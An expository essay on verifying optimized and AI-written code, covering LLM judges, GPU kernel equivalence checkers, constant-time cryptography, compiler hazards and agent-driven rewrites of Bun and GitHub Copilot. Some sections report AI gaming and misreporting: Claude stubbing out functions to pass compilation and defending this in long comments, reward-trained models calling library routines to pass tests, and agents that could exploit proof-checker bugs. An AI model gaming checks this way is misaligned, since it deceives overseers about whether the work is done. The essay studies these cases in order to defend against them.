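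*Enhancing Translation Validation of Compiler Transformations with Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether language models could judge 80 compiler transformations, about half of them correct. GPT-3.5 was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and GPT-4 was right 64% of the time. The best specially trained model reached 88%. Current models are far more capable, but *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that five models judging code without running it still often rejected correct programs and sometimes accepted faulty ones. More elaborate instructions made false rejections more common.

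The error rate of such a judge is also hard to measure. Shah and Shrestha note that it depends on both the model and the kernel being judged, so someone has to measure it separately for each combination. A search that uses the judge to select code could also come to favour code that only looks right, perhaps because of reassuring comments, over correct code.

### Checkers for GPU kernels

Several groups have responded by building checkers that reason about all inputs. Unlike the earlier equivalence checkers, these have to deal with data races, because GPU threads share memory and run in no fixed order. A data race occurs when two threads use the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which goes first. The program's result may then change from run to run. Programmers prevent data races with barriers, which are points where threads wait for one another.

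Volta, which Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, present as the first equivalence checker for GPU kernels, runs both programs on symbols instead of numbers. Each output becomes a formula in the inputs, and Volta then decides whether the two formulas are equal. For a softmax of two numbers, the reference gives the first output as

e^x₁ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂)

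while a common faster method first subtracts the larger input, M:

e^(x₁ − M) / (e^(x₁ − M) + e^(x₂ − M))

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second formula by e^M gives the first, so the two are equal. Volta follows only one order of the threads, which is enough because Driscoll and colleagues proved that every order leads to the same formula if there is no race or deadlock. They also proved that Volta is sound, and complete for kernels whose sizes, memory addresses and branches are all known in advance. Volta took less than three minutes on each of their benchmarks.

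*ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to write the annotations and proofs that existing verification tools need. On the 100 simplest KernelBench problems, it proved that 74% of the generated kernels used memory safely and had no data races, but it could prove equivalence for only 14%. One sigmoid kernel had passed its tests even though several groups of threads could write to the same output element, which happened only if the input's length was not a multiple of four. They would all have written the same value, so the race might have been harmless in practice, but the proof tool was right to reject a kernel it could not prove safe.

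*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) covers more complicated code. Experts first describe the GPU and its operations in Lean. Language-model agents then write the proofs, and Lean checks them. For example, a 300-line matrix multiplication with one barrier missing can pass every test on a given GPU, because the threads may happen to finish reading before any of them writes. Nothing guarantees that order, so the proof fails. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, LARK produced verified kernels for all five of the harder tasks in the KernelCraft benchmark. It also verified nine of ten kernels taken from popular software for running language models and found a real data race in the tenth.

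RESOLVE combines tests with proof because no formal model covers all the features of a modern GPU. It first delays some memory operations to see whether the output changes from run to run. An agent then rewrites the candidate and the reference as simpler programs, each of which must match the output of the program it replaces bit for bit in every test. Finally, agents translate the simpler programs into a verification language and prove that both compute the same function of real numbers. An agent defines that function from the reference alone, so the candidate cannot influence the definition.

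Of the 14 kernels that Vedadi Gargary and colleagues took through all these steps, 11 passed. Two others used operations that the proof language did not support, and the last replaced an exponential with an approximation, which is a different function of real numbers. The median time was about 143 minutes per kernel. To test the first step, they inserted 143 synchronization faults into other kernels, and the delays and repeated runs exposed 92 of them. Of the 51 missed faults, three were in code that never ran and 28 never affected the result. The tool could not expose the other 20 because they involved threads that the hardware runs together, which it cannot delay separately.

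Racer looks for bugs in kernels that people already use. Like Volta, it turns each output into an exact formula. It then subtracts one formula from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. In *RACER*, Vu and Tan (2026) ran it on 2,408 kernels from 41 software projects and found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. Volta found nine, and Vu and Tan estimate that even an ideal tester comparing outputs within a tolerance could have found only 47.

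More tests of the same kind would not have been enough to catch the other bugs. Some kernels depended on memory that happened to hold zeros during testing, and some wrote outside their output, which the tests did not check. In one case, the code had to recover a variance v from a stored value equal to 1/√(v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Inverting and squaring the stored value gives v + ε, so the last step should subtract ε. The kernel added it instead and got v + 2ε. This error occurs every time, but with a typical ε of 0.00001 it is small enough to be mistaken for rounding error.

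The five systems differ in what they take for granted and in which correct kernels they turn away:

| System | What it takes for granted | Correct kernels it may reject |
|---|---|---|
| Volta | Exact arithmetic and its model of NVIDIA's instructions | Those that divide the work between groups of threads differently from the reference |
| ProofWright | Its proof tools and a language model's translation of the kernel | Most kernels that do more than treat each element separately |
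| LARK | Exact arithmetic, its GPU model and memory areas large enough for the data | Those for which its agents find no proof |
| RESOLVE | The tests that link each simple program to the original | Approximations, and kernels whose rounding varies from run to run |
| Racer | Exact arithmetic and its model of NVIDIA's instructions | Those whose formulas it cannot simplify, which it reports as "unknown" |

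All five mostly treat numbers as exact real numbers, so they allow a kernel to reorder a sum. But real numbers do not include NaN, and they never overflow. In the softmax example, an input of 100 makes e^100 too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the reference returns NaN while the faster method returns the right answer. A checker that treats the two as equal would also accept replacing the faster method with the reference. It would also accept a kernel that turned NaNs into ordinary numbers, which was the most common defect in Shah and Shrestha's audit.

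In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) therefore reason about floating-point values directly. They found faults in generated kernels that ordinary tests and real-number proofs would both miss. They treat functions such as the exponential as unknown, so a proof holds however the function rounds, provided that the reference and the kernel use the same version of it. As a result, their method cannot justify rewrites that depend on properties of the exponential, including the one in the softmax example. They also criticize ProofWright for relying on a language model to translate the kernel before the equivalence proof, because a mistranslation could lead to a valid proof about the wrong program. Their own translator is an ordinary program that gives the same result each time, but it handles less of the language.

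### Enumeration, random search and trained models

Blind enumeration weakens a check mainly by trying so many programs. In a search by length like Massalin's, the check has to reject every shorter program before the search reaches the right one. If the shortest correct x86 program has three instructions, a check that accepts one wrong program in 10,000 would accept about 2,900 of the 29 million two-instruction sequences first. But enumeration doesn't use earlier results to choose later programs, so a wrong program that passes doesn't make the next one more likely to pass. An overseer can therefore estimate the error rate from a sample and strengthen the check accordingly.

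Random search weakens a check more when a score guides it. STOKE favors changes that make more of the output bits correct on its tests, so it spends most of its time among programs that nearly pass. A wrong program from that group is much more likely to pass than a wrong program chosen at random, so a sample of random programs would greatly underestimate the error rate. STOKE can rely on such a score because a solver makes the final decision. STOKE also starts a new search for each reference program, so a trick that works in one case does not spread to others.

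Training a model on the results of a check removes that last protection. Suppose a model uses a shortcut in one answer out of 10,000, and the shortcut passes the check 90% of the time, while honest attempts pass 10% of the time. If each round of training teaches the model to reproduce the mix of answers that passed, the odds of the shortcut rise ninefold per round. It makes up about 40% of the answers after four rounds and more than 85% after five. Real training is less regular, but it also tends to reinforce whatever passes, so the error rate the overseer measured at the start will soon be wrong.

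MusaCoder is a family of models trained partly by rewarding kernels that pass automatic tests. Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *MusaCoder* that models trained this way tend to call PyTorch's own routines instead of writing a kernel. Such a program gives the right answer, so even a perfect equivalence checker would accept it, and their test system needs a separate rule to detect and penalize it. The system also rewards speed only after a kernel has passed the correctness tests. The larger MusaCoder model beat Claude Opus 4.7 on KernelBench for both correctness and speed. But KernelBench also tests kernels by running them on sample inputs, so we can't tell from the score alone how much of the lead comes from better kernels and how much from a closer fit to this kind of test.

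A model can also learn shortcuts from other systems' output. The kernels Shah and Shrestha audited came from examples meant for training, and a model trained on them will imitate the broken kernels along with the sound ones.

A test loses some of its value each time its results are used to guide the search. The additional inputs from Zhang, Yu and colleagues revealed shortcuts partly because the models had not seen those inputs. The team's code is now public, however, and a model rewarded for passing those tests too could find kernels that pass them but fail elsewhere. An overseer can slow this loss by keeping one set of tests out of the search and using it once, on a few final candidates.

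Searching against a sound checker does not weaken it in this way, because a wrong program will not pass however many are tried. The search can exploit only errors in the trusted base, such as a mistake in the model of the GPU. Blind enumeration is unlikely to find many of these errors, but a capable model can look for them. Someone working with AI has already produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted because of such an error.

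## What an equivalence check leaves out

Even with a sound checker, the search can change anything the check does not compare. The fourth premise therefore requires the check to cover everything important. An equivalence check compares only final results. Two programs with the same results may still differ in how much time and memory they use, what their timing reveals about secrets, how they handle inputs excluded by a precondition, and how easily people can repair them.

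### Speed and memory

Equivalence works in both directions, so a checker that accepts a fast program in place of a slow one would also accept the reverse. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* introduces a system, LPG, that addresses this by using a model of the processor to count the internal steps each version needs. LPG keeps a rewrite only if the new version needs fewer.

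An estimate like this covers the rewritten fragment but not its effect on the surrounding program. When Sasnauskas and colleagues added their 40 rules to Visual C++, Windows as a whole got smaller but some of its programs grew, mostly because the compiler now inlined more functions. Timing the finished program is more reliable, though only for the inputs and machine tested. People usually measure total memory use by running the finished program too.

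A routine can also misuse memory and still produce the right results. It might read past the end of its input and ignore the extra data, or overwrite a neighbouring value and then restore it. The proofs of correct results in s2n-bignum, an Amazon library tuned by hand and with SLOTHY, do not rule out either error. Since late 2025 the developers have added separate proofs that every read and write stays within stated bounds, and these now cover nearly all the s2n-bignum routines that AWS-LC uses. The added proofs do not establish that a routine stays within its part of the stack. The developers rely on coding discipline and a testing tool for that.

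### Two ways to compare a password

Here are two functions that compare a six-letter guess with a stored password:

```
early exit:
  for i from 1 to 6:
    if guess[i] != secret[i]: return false
  return true

full length:
  diff = 0
  for i from 1 to 6:
    diff = diff | (guess[i] ^ secret[i])
  return diff == 0
```

In the second function, `^` gives zero only if the two letters are the same, and `|` keeps any difference found so far. If the password is "plover", the functions behave like this:

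| Guess | Result of both | Letters compared, early exit | Letters compared, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| banana | false | 1 | 6 |
| pencil | false | 2 | 6 |
| planet | false | 3 | 6 |
| plover | true | 6 | 6 |

Six lowercase letters can form about 309 million passwords. But an attacker who can time the early-exit version precisely can try all 26 first letters, keep the one that takes longest, and move on to the second letter. This takes at most 26 × 6 = 156 guesses. Real timings are noisy, so the attacker would have to repeat each measurement. Even then, the work grows only in proportion to the password's length.

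The two functions are equivalent, so a sound checker would accept either as a replacement for the other. If the full-length version were the reference, a superoptimizer would probably choose the early-exit version, because it usually does less work. The search would then have introduced the leak while working as designed.

### Checking two runs instead of two programs

Code is constant-time if its timing does not depend on secrets. It may still depend on public information, such as the length of a message. To check this, let T(p, s) be the sequence of instructions a program executes and memory addresses it uses when its public input is p and its secret is s. The program passes if:

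for all p, s and s′, T(p, s) = T(p, s′).

The early-exit function fails because, with "planet" as the public guess, it compares three letters if the password is "plover" but only one if it is "banana". The full-length function executes the same instructions in both cases.

An equivalence check compares two programs on the same input, whereas a constant-time check compares two runs of one program on different secrets. Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues built a logic in HOL Light for statements about how two runs relate, and used it to prove some s2n-bignum routines constant-time (*Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, 2025).

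The library's current proofs also rule out instructions such as division, whose duration can depend on their inputs. They cover the routines AWS-LC uses, apart from one whose name marks its timing as variable. But as s2n-bignum's developers point out, no proof about the instruction sequence can guarantee that the hardware runs each instruction in constant time. ARM and Intel promise this for listed instructions when the processor is in a particular mode, while AMD has no equivalent. The proofs also don't cover leaks through changes in the processor's clock speed, or through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before determining whether they are needed.

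### Compilers that undo the protection

s2n-bignum's proofs concern the final machine code. Proofs about source code can fail to protect a secret, because the compiler may put back the branch that the programmer avoided. To choose between x and y without a branch, cryptographers often write:

(x & mask) | (y & ~mask)

HACL*, a cryptographic library with formally verified source code, uses a mask that is all ones or all zeros, depending on a secret bit. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) found in *Breaking Bad* that LLVM's main peephole optimizer replaced the masking code with a `select` instruction. On some processors, LLVM then turned the `select` into a conditional jump. Each step preserves the result, so Alive would not reject either one.

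Schneider and colleagues compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six kinds of processor, using many versions of GCC and LLVM. They ran each algorithm with different keys and compared the instructions and addresses, leaving out leaks they had traced to the source code. Of 5,716 compiled programs, 7.5% had a secret-dependent jump and 6.4% had a secret-dependent memory access. Five of the eight libraries were affected. The method can miss leaks, since it compares only eight runs of each algorithm, and it doesn't show which leaks an attacker could exploit.

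One remedy is to tell the compiler which choices depend on secrets. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) proposes a function, `__builtin_ct_select`, that LLVM must never turn into a branch. LLVM's developers were still testing the change in May 2026. Some cryptographers doubt that such measures will be enough. Bernstein's *Fast, constant-time, correct* (2025) quotes Pornin's prediction that constant-time coding is, or soon will be, "infeasible in all generality". Programmers can avoid the compiler by writing in assembly, but they then need separate code for each kind of processor.

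### Safety checks that a compiler may remove

Compilers can also remove code that a programmer added for safety. Oh and Kim (2026), in *Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing*, give this example in C:

```
if (offset + 10 < offset) abort();
```

The programmer expects the sum to wrap around to a negative number if it is too large. If `offset` is 2,147,483,640, adding 10 would give −2,147,483,646, and the program would stop. But signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler may treat the test as always false and delete it along with the call to `abort`.

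This satisfies the refinement rule, because the reference's behaviour is undefined on every input that causes an overflow, but the programmer wrote the test to catch those inputs. Testing whether `offset` is greater than 2,147,483,637 would have worked, because that comparison cannot overflow.

A similar deletion caused a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, CVE-2009-1897. The code read data through a pointer before testing whether the pointer was null. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so the compiler could assume the pointer was valid and delete the test. *SoK* (2018), a survey of tools for detecting such errors, uses this vulnerability as an example.

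Other cases involve no undefined behaviour. *CISB-Bench* (2026), a collection of security bugs introduced by compilers, mentions cases where the compiler deletes instructions that erase secrets. A program may overwrite a key with zeros after using it. Nothing reads the zeros afterwards, so they are not a live output, and the compiler may remove the overwrite and leave the key in memory. A checker could prevent this by treating that memory as live, but someone would have to think to specify that.

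Oh and Kim built CISBFuzz to look for checks that LLVM 18 removes or corrupts. They started from 34 programs containing security-related checks, made ten random changes to each program's LLVM code, and discarded the 110 variants that failed even without optimization. They then compared optimized and unoptimized versions of the remaining 230 and found 23 new cases. Four appeared only after the tool varied the program's inputs.

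These 23 cases are weak evidence about ordinary programs. In the case Oh and Kim describe in detail, their own tool had inserted the undef value that let LLVM discard the test. They acknowledge that a compiler might never generate such code from real source. The optimized program also always took the branch labelled "failed", so it would have refused everyone, including attackers. LLVM's developers closed all 23 reports, saying that the optimizations were intended and that programmers are responsible for avoiding undefined behaviour.

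*Not So Fast* (2020) cites 2015 work by D'Silva and others showing that optimizations with formal correctness proofs can still make a program leak information or remove its security code. Programmers can look for undefined behaviour with LLVM's sanitizer, which adds checks that run with the program. According to Sasnauskas and colleagues, the sanitizer can detect every kind of undefined behaviour that Souper exploits, but only in runs where that behaviour occurs.

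### Excluded inputs and inherited mistakes

An equivalence check with a precondition covers only the inputs that meet it, but the program may later receive others. Some s2n-bignum routines require numbers already smaller than the modulus, and some forbid the input and output from overlapping in memory. On inputs that violate such conditions, the reference might still work well while a candidate that passed the check gives nonsense. The developers state these conditions in their proofs, but people must check by hand that each call meets them. The developers plan to add machine-checkable contracts.

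Equivalence also preserves the reference's bugs. Suppose a reference program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It is right from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 2100. A correct equivalence checker would accept a faster program with the same mistake and reject one that handled 2100 properly. To find the mistake, someone has to compare the reference with an independent definition. The s2n-bignum proofs use mathematical formulas as that definition, and the developers also run standard test suites in case a formula is wrong. They warn that the definitions of newer functions, such as the SHA-3 hash functions, look more like programs, so mistakes in them are harder to rule out.

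How hard such a bug is to fix once someone finds it depends largely on what the team has kept. If they still have the readable reference program, the search and the checker, they can correct the reference and generate a fast version again. With only the optimized code, they first have to work out what it does. An equivalence check doesn't measure how hard the code will be to repair, but an overseer can insist that the team keep the reference.

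### Turning discoveries into general rules

Developers can turn a superoptimizer's discoveries into general rules that people can review, as they did for Visual C++ with discoveries from Souper. Souper's builders also sent LLVM's developers ranked lists of missed optimizations in 2014 and 2015, and the developers implemented some of them by hand. They did not want some of the others, even though those were correct. For example, one replaced two instructions with one, but LLVM's other rules are written for the two-instruction form, so the optimizer would have changed it back.

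For Visual C++, Souper found that (x | 5) & 4 is always 4. In binary, 5 is 101 and 4 is 100, so the first operation sets the only bit that the second one keeps. This and similar examples led the developers to write an analysis that tracks which bits of a value are always zero or always one. The analysis handles many cases that Souper never found.

LLVM's *InstCombine contributor guide* recommends proofs about arbitrary values wherever possible. In one of its examples, a rule replaces the signed integer test x / C < x with x > 0. A proof for C = 123 would succeed, but the rule is wrong for C = 1, because x / 1 is never less than x. Trying to prove the rule for arbitrary C would show that it needs a condition on C. The guide also excludes rules with no practical use, even correct ones, because they take up reviewers' time and make the compiler slower and more complicated.

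Generalizing by hand can be difficult. In one case, an LLVM maintainer wrote, "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold." LPG gives this work to a language model and uses Alive2 to check each proposed rule. It might start from this rewrite, where ⊕ is exclusive or:

((x ⊕ 173) & 94) ⊕ 57 → (x & 94) ⊕ 53

The constants look arbitrary, but 53 is (173 & 94) ⊕ 57. The general rule is:

((x ⊕ A) & B) ⊕ C → (x & B) ⊕ ((A & B) ⊕ C)

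The rule works because applying `& B` to an exclusive or gives the same result as applying it to each operand first and then combining the results with exclusive or. For 8-bit numbers, the rule covers all 16.8 million combinations of constants, and a reviewer can check the reason in a minute.

LPG also generalized the rewrite that the maintainer could not understand. In an 8-bit example, the code negates a number V from 0 to 3, shifts the result right, and combines the negated and shifted values with `|`. If V is 2, its negative is 11111110, shifting that right by two places gives 00111111, and combining them gives 11111111. Every other nonzero V in the range also gives 11111111, and zero gives zero, so the calculation only tests whether V is zero. This holds for any shift from two to six places. LPG's rule gives the permitted shifts for other ranges and widths, and an LLVM maintainer agreed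 that it was correct and general.

LPG generalized 90 of 102 real optimizations. It generalized 74 of the 81 that involved only integers, while Hydra, an earlier tool that searches without a language model, generalized 35. LPG checks integer rules one width at a time, up to 64 bits. Floating-point rules were harder, and LPG failed on 4 of 16. Generalizing a rewrite does not always make it obvious, because the general rule can have conditions that take effort to read, as in the shifting example.

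### Whether anyone needs to understand the code

The best reason to understand an optimization is that people can only write checks for properties they have thought of. Researchers published the first timing attacks on cryptographic software in 1996, nine years after Massalin's paper. Before then, a team could have proved a password comparison correct without considering how long it took. Someone who understands why code works may also notice an unstated assumption, or see that the same idea applies elsewhere, as Visual C++'s developers did.

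Understanding often fails to catch the problems that matter. Massalin's explanation of signum fitted a wrong program at least as well as the right one. HACL*'s developers understood their source code and had proofs about it, but a dangerous jump appeared only after compilation. Once someone discovers a new kind of leak, a team can write a check for it and apply it to thousands of old routines faster than people could reread them. Requiring a general explanation can also mean losing correct optimizations, because developers sometimes abandon those they cannot generalize.

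People use compiled programs without reading the machine code, and they can repair those programs because they understand the source. Machine-found code can work the same way if someone understands the reference and knows which properties to check. For a cryptographic multiplication routine, the list of properties is fairly short and experts have worked on it for decades, so an overseer could reasonably accept a new version unread once it passes the checks for results, memory and timing. A program that handles logins, files and network connections can cause harm in many more ways while returning the right answers, so its overseer would need someone who understands the program well enough to say what else to check.

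## Applying these methods to AI-written software

Programmers now use AI agents to speed up programs, translate them into other languages and add features. When an agent speeds up or translates a program, the old version can serve as the reference, as it does for a superoptimizer. A new feature has no old version, so the four premises are much harder to satisfy.

### Faster code that comes with a proof

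Ye and colleagues' work is the closest to superoptimization. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a function in Lean and asked for a faster one, along with a proof that the two give the same result on every valid input. The agent works on the code and the proof together. Getting stuck on a proof doesn't show whether the new code is wrong or the proof is merely unfinished, so the agent has to either try again or switch to a rewrite that is easier to justify.

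One of the functions finds the element that makes up more than half of a list. The original counts every element and then searches the counts, while the agent's version stops as soon as one count passes half the list's length. For 7, 7, 2, 7, 7, 5, 1, it stops at the fifth number, because four of the seven elements are already known to be 7. Stopping early is safe only because two different elements cannot both make up more than half the list. The agent proved this by showing that their counts add up to at most the list's length. Its version was 3.74 times as fast as the original.

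To accept a rewrite, Ye and colleagues copy the agent's new definitions and proof into a fresh copy of the original code and apply four rules:

1. Every existing definition must stay the same, byte for byte, so the agent cannot change the reference to match its own code.
2. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, so the agent cannot simply assume the result.
3. The new function may not tell the compiler to run other code in its place. Otherwise the agent could prove one function correct and supply another.
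4. Lean's kernel must check every step itself, without the native evaluation that made the false "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem possible.

They also reject definitions that would change what "equal" means for the data involved.

Agents produced faster, proved versions of 156 of the 189 functions in Verina, a collection of small programming tasks in Lean. The largest speedups, up to 128,292 times, came from replacing a loop that adds up a series with a formula, much as n(n + 1)/2 replaces 1 + 2 + … + n. But the median speedup over all 189 functions was 1.12 times, and only 71 became more than 1.25 times as fast. Verina's reference implementations also leave room for easy gains, because they were written more for correctness than for speed. Some of the smallest improvements could be timing noise, although Ye and colleagues alternated runs of the old and new versions to reduce it.

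They then tried 17 applications that other agents had translated into Lean from C, C++, Go and Rust. This time the agent also chose which functions to rewrite. It produced 92 proved rewrites, which were on average 1.86 times as fast as the functions they replaced. The applications ran faster in 47 of 51 test scenarios, but the average speedup was only 1.12 because most of each program had not changed. For example, if a function takes 23% of the running time and becomes 1.86 times as fast, the whole program becomes about 1.12 times as fast.

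The optimized Lean applications still took nearly seven times as long as the originals on average, and were faster in only 3 of the 51 scenarios. Translating the applications into Lean had slowed them down far more than the proved rewrites sped them up. The experiment therefore shows that agents can optimize realistic code with proofs, but it did not produce a faster application for people to use. To avoid this slowdown for Rust code, Ye and colleagues suggest using Aeneas to translate two versions of a function into Lean and having an agent prove the translations equal. Users could then run the faster Rust version directly, but they would have to trust Aeneas's translation.

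### Old programs as references

In these experiments the first premise was easy to satisfy, because the old function was the reference. The old function also determined details that someone writing a specification might forget. One of the applications, a command-line tool called Cheat, combines its users' notes into one list and keeps only the last note with each title. Suppose the notes arrive as A1, B1, A2, where A1 and A2 have the same title. The old function returns B1, A2. A rewrite that put A2 in A1's place would return A2, B1, the same notes in a different order. The agent's rewrite goes through the list backwards, keeping track of the titles already found, and keeps the original order, without which the agent could not have proved the two functions equal.

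People often rewrite a program to change behavior they dislike, and a checker that demands exact equivalence would reject those changes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how copies of Claude translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from a language called Zig into Rust in 11 days. Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig had a long history of memory errors, such as using memory after freeing it or never freeing it, and Rust prevents many of these. Sumner, who created Bun and works for its owner, Anthropic, counts 128 bugs in the last Zig release that the Rust version fixes.

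Even the old program's tests required one behavior that was accidental. A test expected Bun to report an error when it read settings nested 25,000 levels deep, a depth at which the Zig version ran out of stack space. The Rust version needed less stack, so it read the settings successfully and failed the test.

An old program therefore does not define exactly what people want, but it is a much better starting point than nothing, because a team can list 128 exceptions far more easily than it can specify half a million lines of code. Refinement also removes some of the conflict by letting the new program do anything where the old one had undefined behaviour. The team must then decide separately what the new program should do in those cases.

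### What a checker can settle

The main difficulty with the second premise is that ordinary applications do things no checker can yet reason about. Ye and colleagues proved equality only for functions whose effects Lean itself defines. This excludes functions that read files or use the network, because Lean's logic does not describe what those operations do. Both versions also had to be written in Lean, and hardly any real applications were.

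They therefore built AQUEDUCT, the system of agents that made the translations. Three agents each translate the program, following different plans so that they make different mistakes. Other agents write tests, partly by looking for inputs on which the three translations disagree. A conventional program then picks the translation that agrees most with the original, and more agents repair it until it passes every test or the budget runs out. Ye and colleagues tried this on 40 programs, including the 17 they later optimized. The translations passed 87.7% of the hidden tests that the originals passed, compared with 68.2% for translations by a single agent.

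The proofs come after this step and show that the optimized Lean code matches the translated Lean code. Only tests connect the translation to the original program, so any translation mistake they miss becomes part of the reference against which the optimized code is proved correct.

The agents' own tests also made the translations look more correct than they were. The translation of 7zip, a compression program with about 253,000 lines, passed 541 (93%) of the 579 tests the agents had written for it, but only 63% of the hidden tests. When Ye and colleagues planted 190 faults in the original programs, the agents' tests detected 101 of them.

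Sumner also relied on tests, but people had written Bun's tests over years of development. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. Before Sumner accepted the Rust version, it passed all 60,624 tests on Linux, which make about 1.39 million separate checks, and he made sure that Claude had not skipped or deleted any. Two more copies of Claude reviewed every line, and Sumner read much of the code beside the original.

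Anthropic reports that 19 regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did, nevertheless surfaced after the merge. Sumner explains four:

| Zig version | Rust version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| An internal check always ran, and also updated some data | The released program left out the check, and the update with it | Live reloading broke in some projects |
| A conversion ignored a leftover byte | The conversion treated a leftover byte as a fatal error | Bun crashed on some text |
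| A list of file names grew in blocks of 2,048 | A placeholder made the blocks 64 long | The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and large projects reached it |
| Bun processed colour codes before inserting names | Bun processed them afterwards | The name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" |

Sumner says most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. A reader comparing the versions line by line could easily approve such code. An equivalence proof would have exposed the differences but would have needed formal descriptions of Zig, Rust and the large C and C++ libraries that Bun uses.

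By ordinary software standards, 19 known regressions is a good result for a program of this size, and Sumner's team has fixed them all. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the Rust version since June 2026, which Willison (2026) confirmed by inspecting the installed program. Still, all 19 regressions got past more than a million checks, so passing those checks was not evidence of equivalence.

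For some programs, we can compare intermediate results as well as final output, which can reveal errors that would rarely affect that output. In a February post, Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used agents to translate a JavaScript engine's parser and bytecode generator from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust. The developer required both versions to produce identical syntax trees and bytecode, and reported no regressions. The job was far smaller than Bun, and the developer had picked it partly because the code was self-contained and had extensive tests.

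GitHub reduced the risk by replacing its program one component at a time. Its developers used agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot programming assistant, moving it from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of this size as unaffordable before agents. The project took about three and a half months and cost around $120,000 in AI usage, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). The developers shipped 135 releases during the rewrite, so if a component failed in use, they would have had only a small recent change to examine.

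InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) says that the project used automated tests and human review, and that the changes arrived in 128 batches. The batches averaged more than 6,000 lines, and *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that no human read all of the Rust. Engineer's Codex doesn't list what broke, but it warns that agents tend to miss an old system's hidden behaviour, as happened with Bun.

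The second premise holds for many functions that only compute a result, and agents are extending it to harder ones, but it does not yet hold for whole applications. A company may reasonably accept that limitation for a programming tool, because users report faults and developers can fix them within days, but it would be unwise to accept unread code in a pacemaker on that basis.

### Agents that find a way around the check

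Sumner's account includes a case of reward hacking. When the Rust code had about 16,000 compiler errors, he told Claude to get everything to compile. Claude began swapping the functions that contained errors for stubs, which compile but don't do the function's job. It also wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner then told the reviewing copies of Claude to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

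Those reviewers saw only the changed code, without the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. This sometimes worked well. For example, one reviewer noticed that the new code freed a block of memory that a library was still using and would later free again. The code had compiled and looked plausible. But none of the copies stopped the 19 regressions. The writer and the reviewers were copies of the same model, so they may have shared blind spots.

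Programs can also pass tests with subtler tricks. Ye and colleagues mention that one program in a system called Jitskit seemed to run six times faster because it regenerated the test values as needed instead of storing them. A proof that the optimized program is equal to the original rules out this trick.

With such a proof it is even safe to show the agent the inputs that will measure its speed. Suppose the agent expects most lists to arrive already sorted. It can write a fast function g that is right only for sorted lists, prove that g agrees with the reference f on those, and combine the two:

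h(x) = g(x) if x is sorted, and f(x) otherwise.

The combined function h equals f on every input. If the agent guessed wrong about the lists, h will be slower than expected but still correct.

A capable agent could attack the proof checker instead, as people working with AI did when they found the bugs in Lean's kernel in 2026. The acceptance rules do not protect against this, because they rely on the kernel. Ye and colleagues ran their timings on Lean 4.18.0, which was released before those bugs were fixed. If they also checked the proofs with that version, the kernel may still have had some of the bugs.

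There is little reason to think any accepted proof exploited one. The rewrites that Ye and colleagues describe are recognizable improvements, and the timing runs required the old and new functions to give matching outputs. An overseer who expected an agent to try such an exploit could run each proof through several up-to-date checkers, which should take little compute for proofs about single functions.

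### What matching results can hide

In the Zig version of Bun, every call to the built-in tool for packaging a project leaked about 3 megabytes of memory. After 2,000 calls on the same project, the Zig version was using 6,745 megabytes, while the Rust version was using 609. A checker that compared only the packaged projects the two versions produced would have missed the leak.

Proved rewrites can also have hidden drawbacks of this kind. Several of the agents' improvements return early or add a fast path for common inputs, which could cause a timing leak in code that handles passwords.

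For an ordinary application, the list of such properties may never end. It includes memory use, response times, error messages, the order in which the program writes files, and how it behaves when the network fails. This matters most when an agent replaces a whole program at once. If the agent replaces only one function and proves the new one equal to the old, the file and network code stays the same. The overseer then mainly has to consider time, memory and secrets, and can measure the first two.

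After a complete translation, developers can only keep looking for errors. Sumner's team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and ran Bun's parsers on automatically generated inputs about 100 billion times, which led to around 15 proposed fixes. These checks do not show how many kinds of error the team has not thought to look for.

To keep the code easy to repair, Sumner had Claude follow the Zig code closely, even where Rust programmers would normally write it differently, so that anyone who knew the old program could find their way around the new one. Ye and colleagues' method also leaves developers a simple function to change, though each change needs a new proof and perhaps a new optimization.

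### New features and the specification problem

OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a project in which three engineers directed agents that wrote about a million lines of code over five months. The agents had no earlier human-written code to follow, so the engineers could not compare the software with an old version. Engineer's Codex says new software is harder for agents than rewrites for this reason. People often discover what they want only by trying the software, and some requirements, such as how a screen should feel to use, are hard to state.

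To prove new code correct, someone has to write a specification, a formal statement of what the code must do. The proof guarantees only what the specification states. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) applies this approach to cryptographic code that companies already use. Aeneas or a similar tool translates the Rust code into Lean, people state the properties the code should have, people and AI provers write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them.

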